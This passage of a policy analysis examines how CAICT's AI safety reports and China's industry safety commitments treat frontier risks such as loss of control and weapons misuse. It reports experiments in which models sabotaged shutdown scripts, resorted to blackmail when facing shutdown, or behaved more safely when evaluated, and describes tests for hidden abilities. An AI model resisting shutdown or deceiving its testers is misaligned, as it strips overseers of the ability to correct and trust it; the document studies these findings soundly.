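CAICT cites scientists to support the claim that risks are interlinked. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, to which 75 experts contributed, describes conditions that make many risks worse at once, such as opaque models and competition that tempts developers to neglect safety. CAICT also summarises a *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks, whose authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. According to the summary, advanced AI could worsen injustice, destabilise society and automate war and crime. CAICT omits the warning in the article's abstract about an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI.

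This is weak evidence of a trend. CAICT would have to compare earlier documents with later ones to show that people's understanding of risk has changed, but nearly all of its examples date from 2023 or 2024. The oldest is its own white paper, which it counts as an example of the new systematic approach.

The chapter is more useful as evidence that CAICT's researchers were familiar with several of the main international texts on catastrophic risk by the end of 2024. If they gave loss of control little attention in their own advice to companies, it wasn't because they hadn't heard of it.

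### Whose warnings are they?

CAICT endorses some warnings and reports others without saying whether it agrees. The table covers the main mentions of loss of control, weapons, autonomy or extreme risk in the two December reports.

| Report | Passage | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Governance | Loss of control or wrong decisions inside a running system cause operational risks | CAICT |
| Risk Governance | Misuse of weapons capabilities could threaten all of humanity | CAICT, with OpenAI as support |
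| Risk Governance | Adapting another developer's model raises the risk of errors and loss of control | Brookings Institution |
| Risk Governance | Misuse of frontier models, or an accidental loss of control, could be catastrophic | Bletchley Declaration |
| Risk Governance | Autonomy is a core risk category | Britain's AI Safety Institute |
| Risk Governance | AI may gain more freedom under less supervision | International Scientific Report |
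| AI Development | Misuse or loss of control harms people and organisations, as in fraud with faked faces and voices | CAICT |
| AI Development | Frontier models could cause uncontrollable extreme risks in the CBRN field | CAICT |
| AI Development | AI could have serious unintended consequences and compares with nuclear weapons | UN Secretary-General António Guterres |

CAICT itself warns about weapons. It also uses the term "loss of control" in its own words, but only for malfunctions and everyday harm. The warnings closest to the narrow sense of that term all come from others.

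CAICT still gives them a form of approval by presenting them as signs of a deepening understanding of risk. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it is not simply a foreign view. Caution about speculation may partly explain why CAICT cites others on a danger that nobody has yet observed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CAICT predicted extreme CBRN risks "in future" on its own authority.

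Neither report discusses a model that deceives its testers or overseers. The Risk Governance Report mentions deception only in the form of deceptive AI-generated content, which 20 technology companies promised to fight when they met at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The AI Development Report mentions that Britain's open-source testing tool, Inspect, can assess a model's autonomy. However, its outlook presents agents' ability to carry out tasks and improve themselves as a way to widen the use of AI, and does not mention the risks.

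### One risk through the four steps

The main practical part of the Risk Governance Report is a four-step scheme for organisations that supply AI technology or applications. CAICT gives no worked example, so suppose a company is about to launch a general-purpose chatbot and one of its engineers worries that it could help a user make a biological weapon.

The first step, **system governance** (系统治理), is preparation. The company appoints a risk team under a senior leader, with specialists in law and technical security, and defines who is responsible for risk at each stage of development. It also trains its staff, writes emergency plans and checks its suppliers of data, software and hardware. The engineer would then know whom to tell, and someone would be responsible for following up.

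In **risk identification** (风险识别), the company looks for problems in both parts of the taxonomy. For the technical part, CAICT advises the company to check for poisoned data, attack its own model with altered inputs, scan software for back doors and watch for misuse of its computing resources.

But weapons misuse belongs to the other part, the risks that arise from use, which CAICT covers in a single sentence. CAICT tells companies to assess these risks, install systems that detect abnormal behaviour and use review tools throughout the process. Detecting abnormal behaviour might catch a user who asks a suspicious series of questions after launch, but the company wouldn't learn from it beforehand whether the answers would help someone make a weapon.

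CAICT also recommends red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Its red team mainly looks for security holes in code and ways to trick the model into bad output. To test for the weapons risk, the company would need people who know enough biology to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. CAICT advises working with experts from other fields, which could include biologists, but it doesn't mention them or propose such a test.

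The third step, **risk assessment** (风险评估), begins with estimating how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, in order to give it a "potential loss value" (潜在损失值). CAICT lists losses such as financial damage, harm to the company's reputation, compensation, criminal penalties and damage to social order and ethics. It suggests tools such as probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an event and its likely loss, and computer simulations, for example of how the effects of an incident spread through a social network.

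These methods work well for fraud, where a company can count past cases. For a biological attack, the result depends almost entirely on a guess about its probability. If a company estimates the damage at 10 trillion yuan and the chance at one in 100,000 a year, the expected loss is 100 million yuan a year. If it puts the chance at one in 10 million, the expected loss falls to 1 million yuan. Past attacks can't be used to determine which estimate is right, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to prefer the lower one.

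Finally, in **risk response** (风险应对), the company chooses what to do by weighing costs and benefits. If it can't quickly reduce a high-priority risk that would have a large effect, it should first consider postponing or cancelling deployment. If a cheap measure would work, the company should use that instead, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data or filtering the chatbot's answers. It can accept low-priority risks and keep monitoring them, or buy insurance where the possible loss is large for the company but small for society.

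The company then measures the remaining risk and decides whether the chatbot is fit to launch. This improves on the 2023 blue report, which had no comparable procedure for deciding against a launch based on an assessment.

The procedure still has gaps. It can stop deployment but not training, so the company could build a more capable successor. It also has no separate rule for models whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can't reliably monitor or withdraw such a model once others have copies, so the decision before release matters far more. CAICT raises the problem of open-source models in its opening chapter, but as a problem for governments.

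The AI Development Report contains a shorter version of the scheme, without system governance as a separate step. It gives a role to organisations that use AI applications as well as those that supply the technology and the applications, whereas the Risk Governance Report assigns responsibilities only to the suppliers. This omission matters because a laboratory or company that uses a powerful model can help prevent misuse by controlling which of its staff have access.

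### Who decides what is acceptable?

CAICT reasonably assumes that nobody can remove all risk or should try to, so it says companies should rank risks by comparing the severity of each with the acceptable level of risk. Priority is high if severity is far above that level, medium if the two are about equal, and low if severity is far below it. The ranking has no grade for risks only moderately above the acceptable level, where many of the hardest decisions probably lie.

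The grade depends on the acceptable level of risk, which the company sets itself. CAICT's guidance on judging the risk that remains after safety measures refers to the level "set by the enterprise" (企业设定的). CAICT says the company should keep this standard flexible and review its grades as circumstances change. The standard may depend on law, industry standards, social ethics, economic development, and the company's own technical ability and resources.

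One argument for this arrangement is that the company knows its system better than any outsider does. Another is that a fixed national standard for all AI would be too strict for film recommendations or too lax for hospitals, where fewer errors are tolerable.

The argument is much weaker for a biological weapon. The victims would mostly be people who had never used the chatbot, and the damage could exceed what the company could pay. CAICT says that the evaluation should establish what individuals, organisations and society can accept, but it doesn't suggest how a company would find out what society accepts. It also doesn't propose that a regulator approve the acceptable level of risk or that companies publish it. Two companies could follow CAICT's advice and find the same danger in their models, and one could cancel its launch while the other went ahead.

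CAICT knew of a more binding approach. Its survey of international practice notes that sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set "risk thresholds" and to pause development and deployment if the risks became too great. CAICT's own scheme doesn't require companies to set thresholds in advance, and CAICT doesn't explain why.

The recommendations at the end of the report give the government a larger role. CAICT asks it to create a standard that grades risks by technical complexity and field of use, with corresponding rules, and a national database to support monitoring and early warnings. CAICT also wants China to explore an international platform for sharing information on AI risks and holding joint exercises.

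Technical complexity is a poor measure of dangerous capability, since a complex system may be harmless. Field of use doesn't help much in grading a general-purpose chatbot, which people can use for school essays or for chemistry. The Carnegie Endowment notes that TC260 later included a rubric for categorising and grading AI risks in version 2.0 of its framework. That met CAICT's general request for grading, though other bodies wanted it too.

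### The blue book and the report with Alibaba Cloud

The AI Governance Blue Book seems to have had a different purpose from the Risk Governance Report. In the preface to its January 2026 report, CAICT draws on the blue book and the 2021 white paper for the overall requirements of AI governance. It cites the Risk Governance Report and a 2022 safety framework as earlier work on industry practice.

Concordia AI summarizes the four 2024 reports in one sentence, which doesn't distinguish between them or between CAICT's own warnings and those CAICT repeats from others. The Risk Governance Report gives its own clear warning about weapons but only repeats others' warnings about loss of control. The summary is therefore a reason to think that the blue book names frontier risks, but not that CAICT endorses the blue book's warnings or ties any measure to them.

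The September report, *大模型安全研究报告（2024 年）* ("Foundation Model Safety Research Report"), came from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and more than thirty other organisations. Its preface describes three new risks from large models: hallucination, attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, and models enabling ordinary people to carry out cyberattacks (网络攻击平民化).

This third risk is closer to frontier risk, because it concerns what a model enables people to do to others. But it could also cover a great deal of petty crime, and the preface doesn't specify how serious the attacks might be. The preface also presents the technology as an opportunity, since a model that can reason and plan could help defend networks.

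### How the reports answer the four questions

Both the Risk Governance Report and the AI Development Report name frontier risks. They directly name the risk of AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, but mention loss of control in the narrow sense only when citing other people's warnings.

Frontier risk doesn't quite have its own category. Weapons misuse is a separate item, which it wasn't in 2023, but it is in the same level as energy use, the level for all of humanity. Loss of control isn't an item in either taxonomy.

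The Risk Governance Report gives a general method that a company could use to measure any risk, but it has no test or indicator for weapons knowledge and no threshold for either frontier risk. The AI Development Report has no such method. In its outlook, CAICT calls for better tools to test models for toxicity, robustness and fairness, none of which measures weapons knowledge.

The Risk Governance Report ties an action to the result of a risk assessment. It advises companies to consider postponing or cancelling a launch if they can't quickly reduce a high-priority risk. Each company estimates the danger itself and decides what level is acceptable. The AI Development Report recommends measures such as encryption, content tests and filters, but it doesn't link any of them to the extreme risks it warns about.

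## How does CAICT's report of January 2026 treat frontier risk?

CAICT's *Research Report on AI Safety Governance*, published in January 2026, almost reverses the pattern of 2024. It warns in CAICT's own words that AI might escape human control, and cites experiments from 2025, but it no longer lists the misuse of weapons knowledge among the risks of AI.

According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which covers a slide version of the report, the four authors come from CAICT, the industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help, so some of the companies the advice is meant for contributed to the report.

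### Safety for the sake of "AI Plus"

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion on "AI Plus" (人工智能+), its policy of spreading AI through the whole economy and society. CAICT describes the policy as a flywheel, in which new technology leads to new uses, which lead to more new technology. It argues that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" (安全内核) inside the flywheel.

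This gives companies a commercial reason to care about *anquan*. A hospital won't keep paying for a system that invents diagnoses. That reason is much weaker for frontier risk, because the hospital loses nothing if the same model could also help a stranger make a weapon.

CAICT says that governance worldwide has shifted from "macro" risks (宏观风险) to the risks that hold back industry. It says France was pragmatic to call the 2025 AI summit an "action summit" instead of a "safety summit". It also sees a turn towards practical applications in Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance"), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai by Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), cites the same two changes as signs that Western governments are playing down safety. CAICT's reading better suits its job of promoting AI Plus.

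### Why older security methods fit poorly

CAICT gives four reasons why companies can't simply extend their network and data security to AI.

- **Risks have more varied carriers.** An attacker can hide a threat in training data, in a plain-language prompt or in the software around a model. Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own machines, left a network port open without a password when companies used it to install DeepSeek. Outsiders could have stolen data or fed the system false information.
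- **Defences are immature.** Anyone who can write a sentence can try to talk a model past its restrictions. Defenders must protect the data, the model and the development process separately, which CAICT compares to replacing one wall with many pieces of a puzzle.
- **Testing is harder.** Results depend on the setting and are difficult to reproduce. As in 2023, institutions also lack shared methods and indicators.
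- **Old management methods don't fit.** Data security rules often omit the origin and cleaning of training data. AI safety usually belongs to one business department, which can't direct the lawyers, engineers and IT staff of a large group. A company that builds on another firm's model can't inspect it and can only add filters or a knowledge base afterwards.

These are mostly everyday security problems, but the difficulty of testing leads CAICT to discuss frontier risk. It argues that because nobody knows the limits of a large model's abilities, companies must prepare for unknown risks as well as known flaws. Its examples are a model's faulty judgement, the failure of value alignment and "technical loss of control" (技术失控).

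CAICT also admits that its analysis is based on current technology and on risks that have already come to light. This is a weakness in the approach, because a company that learns from past failures will be least prepared for a disaster that has no precedent.

### The new list of risks

CAICT still divides risks into those that arise inside a system and those that arise from its use, but it changes much of what each category covers.

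| Origin | Area | Risks | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the system | Opaque models | Polluted training data; errors that nobody can trace | A Tsinghua study that found 46.6 percent of the Chinese vocabulary in GPT models polluted |
| | Growing capability | Hallucination; bias in models that combine text, images and sound; emergent behaviour | Models that resisted shutdown |
| | Attack and defence | Attacks that need no expertise; patchy protection | Users who get past a model's restrictions in ordinary language |
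| Use of the system | New applications | Insecure agents; misuse of open models; flaws in the software supply chain | Ollama's open port |
| | Individuals | Emotional dependence on AI | A lawsuit against OpenAI over a 16-year-old's suicide |
| | Groups | Discrimination | A lawsuit over age bias in Workday's hiring software |
| | Society | False information | More than 930,000 low-quality AI items that the news platform Toutiao blocked in 2024 |

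The new list again includes hallucination, emergence and emotional attachment, which were on the 2023 list. It no longer has the 2024 level for humanity as a whole, and it has no entry for weapons misuse or energy use.

CAICT mentions biological and chemical weapons once in its discussion of management problems, where it says that companies find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as AI replacing jobs or someone using AI for such weapons. That is true, and the 2024 scheme depended on such estimates. But CAICT doesn't offer another way to decide how much protection such a risk deserves.

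In November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that also didn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. Political caution is unlikely to explain the omission, because three days after that report the central government published an arms control white paper that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The January report more likely omits weapons misuse because it is about what keeps companies from using AI, and weapons misuse is rarely one of those obstacles.

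### Loss of control, now with experiments

The January 2026 report's passage on emergence starts much like the 2023 version, but its evidence is far better than the earlier anecdote about a threatening chatbot.

CAICT first cites Palisade Research, an American group that tested whether OpenAI's models would let someone switch them off. The o3 model bypassed or sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Yao and colleagues report 79 percent for o3 in runs without an explicit instruction to cooperate. The two figures suggest that an explicit instruction prevents most, but not all, of this behaviour.

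CAICT also reports that Claude Opus 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, used blackmail in 84 percent of runs when it faced shutdown. The report doesn't mention that Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting shutdown. The result shows what a model can do under pressure, but doesn't estimate how often it would use blackmail in normal use.

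According to a study the report cites, reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters, and agents with memory, behaved more safely under evaluation than in real settings. This finding has the greatest consequences for CAICT's own work because, if models do this, a good score on a safety test may be weak evidence of how they'll behave after release.

CAICT names the American models that misbehaved, but gives only the sizes of the models in this last study. The largest size matches that of DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Readers could easily conclude from the passage that loss of control is a problem with foreign models.

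As in 2023, CAICT treats these behaviours as examples of emergence, and so confuses the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities with the difficulty of controlling its behaviour.

The report's strongest warning comes at the end, where CAICT discusses the distant future. It writes that AI may surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that it is highly uncertain whether such AI would act in line with humanity's core interests. The Risk Governance Report of 2024 had left such warnings to others. CAICT recommends research on building safety into AI from the start, governance that involves many parties, and more international cooperation. It also cites an October 2025 statement on superintelligence as a warning about great risks, but omits the statement's demand to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the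 public supports it.

This long horizon is in some tension with the experiments, which involved models that people were already using. The November report helps explain why. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked risks in that report by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Data leaks from chatbots got medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, got medium-low priority. CAICT considered it very severe, but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

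This ranking counts nearly the same consideration twice, since loss of control is unlikely soon in large part because the technology is immature. It also treats immaturity as a reason to wait, although some protections take years to develop. Unlike a data leak, a loss of control may be impossible to fix after it happens.

### Agents, robots and open models

Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. CAICT says they turn models from "language generators" into "task executors", and mostly treats them as a security problem. Some software for building agents accepts any request from the same machine without checking who sent it, so an intruder could take over the agent's tools.

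CAICT recommends limiting what agents may do, verifying their identity and checking that they respect the rights of users and of the apps they operate. One of its examples is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. When the agent is logged in to a user's email or bank, it pauses if the user leaves, and it asks for confirmation before important actions. These measures make a cooperative agent easier to supervise, but none of them deals with an agent that resists shutdown.

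The report has one sentence on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and it is about progress. CAICT also presents embodied AI as an opportunity in the preface to another January 2026 report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告* ("AI Industry Development Research Report"), describing it as a way for intelligence to leave the "world of bits".

CAICT says that open-source models make AI much easier to obtain and to abuse. Simple safeguards on the developer's servers don't work well once other people run the model themselves. According to ChinAI, the slide version gives the example of KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that people could install in under five minutes. ChinAI also cites an analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming.

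Given this diagnosis, CAICT should advise developers on what to test before they release a model's parameters, or on when to keep them private. It gives no advice on either, although it thanks Alibaba, a major publisher of open models, in the preface.

### A framework that follows the product

The new framework follows a product from design to daily use, whereas the 2024 scheme followed a risk from preparation to response. CAICT calls the new framework "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, which apply across three stages, the verticals of development, deployment and application.

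**Management** comes first. A company writes guidance that its leaders approve, sets up a team of specialists and audits its own work. China Mobile, for example, has issued internal guidance on the risks of AI infrastructure and of supplying and using AI services. At the start of a project, the company assesses how the system could affect individuals, organisations, society and the state. If the system later changes significantly, the company assesses and grades the risk again and starts an emergency response.

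CAICT doesn't explain what this emergency response involves or which grade of risk should trigger it. A November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, was more specific. According to AI Safety in China, the report proposed international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment when someone identifies a catastrophic risk.

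**Development** includes choosing a model for its intended use, screening the training data and aligning the model with safety rules. CAICT describes three training methods:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of questions and safe answers.
2. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to prefer the safe one.
3. In group relative policy optimisation, it writes several answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

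All three methods reward answers that look safe, so they can't by themselves show whether a model has learned to be safe or only to look safe during training. This makes the tests that follow very important.

For **deployment**, CAICT recommends securing the cloud servers, scanning the code and installing filters. Simple filters block forbidden words, more advanced ones assess a user's intent, and others restrict what agents may do. During **application**, the company controls access, labels AI-generated content and watches for abnormal behaviour. It might also track how long people use a chatbot and how emotionally involved they become.

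CAICT also wants companies to cooperate through shared tests, public commitments and exchanges of information about flaws. It has built a database where security firms and independent hackers can report weaknesses in AI systems. It is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which could give some of this advice more weight than it has in a research report.

The framework is broader than its 2024 predecessor but weaker on the most important decision, whether to launch, because it drops the advice to consider postponing or cancelling. Under the framework, companies should test a system before launch, then repair and reinforce it (整改加固) where they find problems. This works for an open network port, but nobody yet knows how to reliably repair a model that deceives its testers.

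### What the company cases cover

CAICT's report includes cases from five industries, but most of them describe a measure without giving any result. The report also has no survey of companies and no count of serious AI incidents.

In finance, companies are exploring a scheme that grades AI by its autonomy, from L1 to L4, and by the risk of the task, such as its effect on customers' money or the market. The scheme deals with financial damage, but developers of frontier models could grade their systems in a similar way, because a system's danger depends on both how much it does by itself and how much damage it could cause. Postal Savings Bank of China filters both the questions that its customer service system receives and the answers it gives.

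The energy cases come closest to controlling an AI that could cause physical harm. In projects such as new smart power plants, the industry requires AI components to detect abnormal operation, check that nobody has altered the model and return to a safe earlier state. In mines, a scheduling system must give its confidence and main reasons for each decision, and built-in safety rules then check the decision again. These engineering controls are sound, but they depend on experts knowing in advance which commands would be dangerous, which is feasible in a mine but much harder for a general-purpose model.

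None of the five sets of cases deals with frontier risk. The medical cases concern accuracy, the transport cases cover in-car assistants and simulated tests of self-driving, and the telecommunications cases are mostly about using AI to improve network security.

### Tests for deception, but no threshold

CAICT's most practical addition on frontier risk is what it calls autonomy testing (自主性测试), aimed at models that follow the rules on the surface while breaking them in substance. It describes three approaches:

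- **Confuse the model about its situation.** Testers build a realistic copy of a working environment, so that the model can't tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use.
- **Set a trap.** Testers disguise an evaluation as a routine task to see whether the model has been hiding abilities, especially in chemistry and biology. CAICT credits this idea to Apollo Research, a British safety organisation.
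- **Read the model's reasoning.** One monitor examines the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers, and another checks the answer.

This is a big step from 2024, when neither of the two December reports discussed deceptive models. The trap is also the only test in the report that looks for dangerous chemical or biological abilities. But CAICT takes all three tests from foreign research and presents them as something to explore. It doesn't say how often companies should run them or what result would count as a failure.

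Such a limit would fit most naturally in CAICT's advice that developers set "risk criteria" (风险准则) for frontier risks. As in 2024, each company sets its own criteria, which determine how much risk it accepts and how it plans its business.

The report's only example of a threshold that blocks a release is version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. CAICT says that OpenAI grades models on four levels in four areas, including persuasion, and deploys only those rated medium risk or below, but this describes the first version, from 2023. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and allowed itself to release models with "high" capability if it judged the safeguards sufficient. The example was therefore out of date when CAICT published the report.

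The four questions get different answers for the two main frontier risks:

| Question | Loss of control | Help with mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Does CAICT name it? | Yes, in its own words | Yes, in passing, as an event of unknown probability |
| Does it have its own category? | No, it comes under growing capability | No, and it has lost the entry it had in 2024 |
| Does CAICT say how to measure it? | It describes experimental tests without a pass mark | Only through the trap for hidden abilities |
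| Does a result oblige anyone to act? | No, beyond general advice to assess and repair | No, beyond the same general advice |

### Later in 2026

In June 2026 CAICT and the security company 360 published *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* ("Research Report on Enterprise Agent Technology and Applications"). In the preface, they call agents that make their own decisions a core engine of business. Their outline of the chapter on operations lists safety, stability and efficiency as goals of managing and testing agents throughout their life cycle. Like CAICT's January report, the report treats agents as products that have to work reliably. CAICT also invited companies to submit products for a new round of safety tests that June and July, according to ChinAI.

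Other Chinese institutions were more direct about frontier risk that year. In July, Yao and colleagues gave loss of control its own heading, discussed AI deception and biological misuse at length, and called for red lines against the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology. Concordia AI also covered version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

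## What did the companies promise in December 2024, and what changed in July 2025?

In the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which the China AI Industry Alliance released in December 2024, companies make promises in their own name, whereas CAICT's research reports give them advice they are free to ignore. The companies call the text their "code of conduct" and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". The six commitments total only about 500 words in English and leave most of the difficult decisions to each company.

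According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies endorsed the text on 24 December 2024. AGORA, which hosts an English copy, dates both its proposal and enactment to 1 December. That is probably a placeholder for an unknown day, so 24 December is the better date.

### Who signed

| Kind of company | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Start-ups that train large models | DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |
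| Internet and technology groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine (part of ByteDance) |
| Older AI companies | iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm |
| Security | 360 |
| Telecommunications | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |

Some of these companies are hard to find on AGORA's English list, which translates their legal names literally. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed only through its cloud business Volcano Engine, so it's unclear whether the promises cover the rest of the group.

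The list includes most of China's leading developers but omits Moonshot AI and StepFun, two start-ups that train large models. A month after the signing, Singer named Moonshot alongside DeepSeek as a company whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1.

The leaders of an absent company may still be concerned about frontier risk. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo, for example, signed the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, in which Chinese and foreign experts warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control.

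By late July 2025 five more companies had joined, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which cites a website that CAICT and the alliance launched. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE. That brought the total to 22. These companies are better known for building AI into their products than for training the most capable models, so their joining adds little on frontier risk.

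### The six commitments

The first commitment, on **safety teams and risk baselines**, requires each signatory to appoint someone to lead its safety work, set up a team to assess risks, and establish procedures for identifying and handling them. Signatories must also set a "risk baseline" (安全风险基线), a minimum level of safety, and take "appropriate" measures when they release a model as open source.

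Each company chooses its own baseline. In English, the baseline should be "realistic", while the Chinese wording of the 2025 version says it should fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), without specifying whose. The commitment also doesn't require a company to take any particular action if a model falls below the baseline. An outsider could ask a company who leads its safety team, but couldn't judge its baseline unless the company published it.

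This commitment has one advantage over the filing rules, which apply only to services for the public. Signatories promise to manage risk throughout development and deployment, which should include powerful models that a company uses only internally. The line on open source is also useful because Chinese companies are especially competitive in open models, as Singer points out. But "appropriate" measures could mean anything from a warning in the licence to months of tests for weapons knowledge.

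The second commitment requires signatories to have specialists **red-team their models before each release or update**. The signatories decide which attacks to try, what counts as a pass and whether to launch after a bad result. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are mostly fields where companies hope to sell AI, and they don't include biology or cyberattacks.

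Outsiders can test a model once it is available, but they can't tell from the model whether the company tested it before release. They also can't assume that red-teaming means looking for catastrophic abilities. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration issued standards that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The questions cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. A related set of sample questions checks whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

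Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to these standards. China Media Project infers that China probably understands "safety" in the pledge mainly as the standards do, with political security first. This is a reasonable warning about the word *anquan*, although the commitments don't mention political content. Two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the standards, so the people involved knew both meanings of the word. A company could still count its compulsory tests for political content as the red-teaming it promised without contradicting the commitments.

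The third commitment covers **data security**. Companies promise to detect data poisoning, where someone plants harmful material in the training data, and to keep that data accurate and reliable. They also promise to encrypt business data, control access to it and prevent their models from revealing it. They choose the technical methods themselves. Outsiders could tell from a leak that a company had failed, but they couldn't assume it had succeeded just because they knew of no leaks.

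This commitment is only weakly connected to frontier risk. Accurate training data could include accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. TC260's September 2024 framework had already recommended keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets, but the companies didn't adopt that measure. They also didn't specifically promise to protect a model's parameters, even though anyone who stole them could remove the developer's safeguards.

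The fourth commitment, on **infrastructure security**, requires companies to monitor the hardware and software that run their AI systems. They must regularly carry out penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and prepare an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities and covers improvements after an incident. The companies decide how often to test and how serious an incident must be to count as an emergency. They also promise to report weaknesses, but don't specify to whom. Outsiders would mostly have to rely on the companies' disclosures to judge whether they kept this commitment.

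The emergency plan is the closest the text comes to a prepared response to danger, but it is for infrastructure problems. A company could have an excellent plan for an intruder on its servers and no plan for one of its own AI agents that began to evade supervision.

**Transparency** is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can look for the required information in a model's documentation or service agreement. Under the fifth commitment, companies must publish what their models can do, where people should use them, what their limits and possible risks are, and how the company governs safety. But the companies decide how much detail to give and don't promise to publish test results, so a sentence warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers would arguably be enough.

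The sixth commitment, on **frontier safety research**, is the only one that alludes to loss of control. Signatories promise to assess risks in new applications such as agents and embodied AI, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". They also promise to share their findings publicly and to develop AI that helps with society's most pressing problems.

An outsider can check whether a company has published such research. But the company chooses the subject and could satisfy the wording with a paper on biased hiring agents. "Uncontrollable elements" is also vague enough to cover both a robot with a faulty arm and an agent that resists shutdown.

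### What changed in July 2025

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partners released a revised version, the 2025 Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI reports that the first five commitments remained unchanged. The English wording has a few small edits, such as "knowledge base" instead of "database", "risk scenarios" instead of "risks", and, in several places, "security and safety" instead of "safety and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so this last change may exist only in English.

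The main changes are in who makes the promises, what the sixth commitment covers and the addition of a seventh.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | The companies that signed | "Members" of CnAISDA, with CAICT in the lead |
| Risks in the sixth commitment | Bias, discrimination, "uncontrollable elements" | Misuse in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios |
| Examples of applications | Agents, embodied AI | None |
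| What companies must do about the risks | Assess them | Assess and prevent them |
| Seventh commitment | None | International cooperation and public education |

The sixth commitment now has a sentence on misuse. In the Chinese text, companies promise to strengthen their study of the risk that someone misuses (滥用) AI systems in frontier fields, and to guard against misuse in "high-danger scenarios" (高危场景). This is a real improvement because a company must do more to prevent harm than to study it, and misuse in high-danger scenarios fairly naturally describes someone using a model to make a weapon.

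But neither language version mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks. "Frontier fields" (前沿领域) could refer to sciences such as biotechnology or to new kinds of AI. At the session where CAICT presented the text, the institute's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That warning is the best evidence that the drafters had weapons in mind.

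The revision also dropped all the examples from 2024, including agents, embodied AI and "uncontrollable elements". Under the commitment's new heading, companies still promise to prevent safety risks in frontier fields, which could cover loss of control. But a company could reasonably argue that it doesn't, because misuse is the only risk the commitment goes on to describe. CAICT described the additions in its release but didn't mention the deletions.

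Political sensitivity doesn't explain the omission very well. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang said AI should always remain under human control. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo that April, warned that AI that directed its own training could go beyond what people could predict or control. The drafters may have thought a general phrase about frontier risks was enough.

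The 2025 text also no longer clearly promises to share the results of risk assessments. In 2024 the promise to share research came right after the promise to assess risks, so it clearly covered those results. In 2025 it is part of the sentence on developing AI for good, and the sentence on misuse, which comes later, has no promise to publish. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons could help someone make one. But a company could still publish that it had run a test and what it decided as a result, and the new wording doesn't clearly require even that.

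The revision shifted the commitments from uncontrollable elements to misuse, but CAICT's own reports shifted emphasis in the opposite direction between 2024 and 2026. The revision therefore seems less likely to be part of a steady change in CAICT's priorities.

Under the new seventh commitment, companies promise to join international discussions of AI safety and share what they have learned about finding, assessing and controlling risks. They also promise public education and skills training. Outsiders could easily check whether a company attended a conference, but the commitment doesn't specify what the company should share there. Some of the international emphasis appears only in the English translation, which changes society's trust to the trust of "the international community" and the "intelligence divide" to the "global intelligence divide".

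### Who launched the new version?

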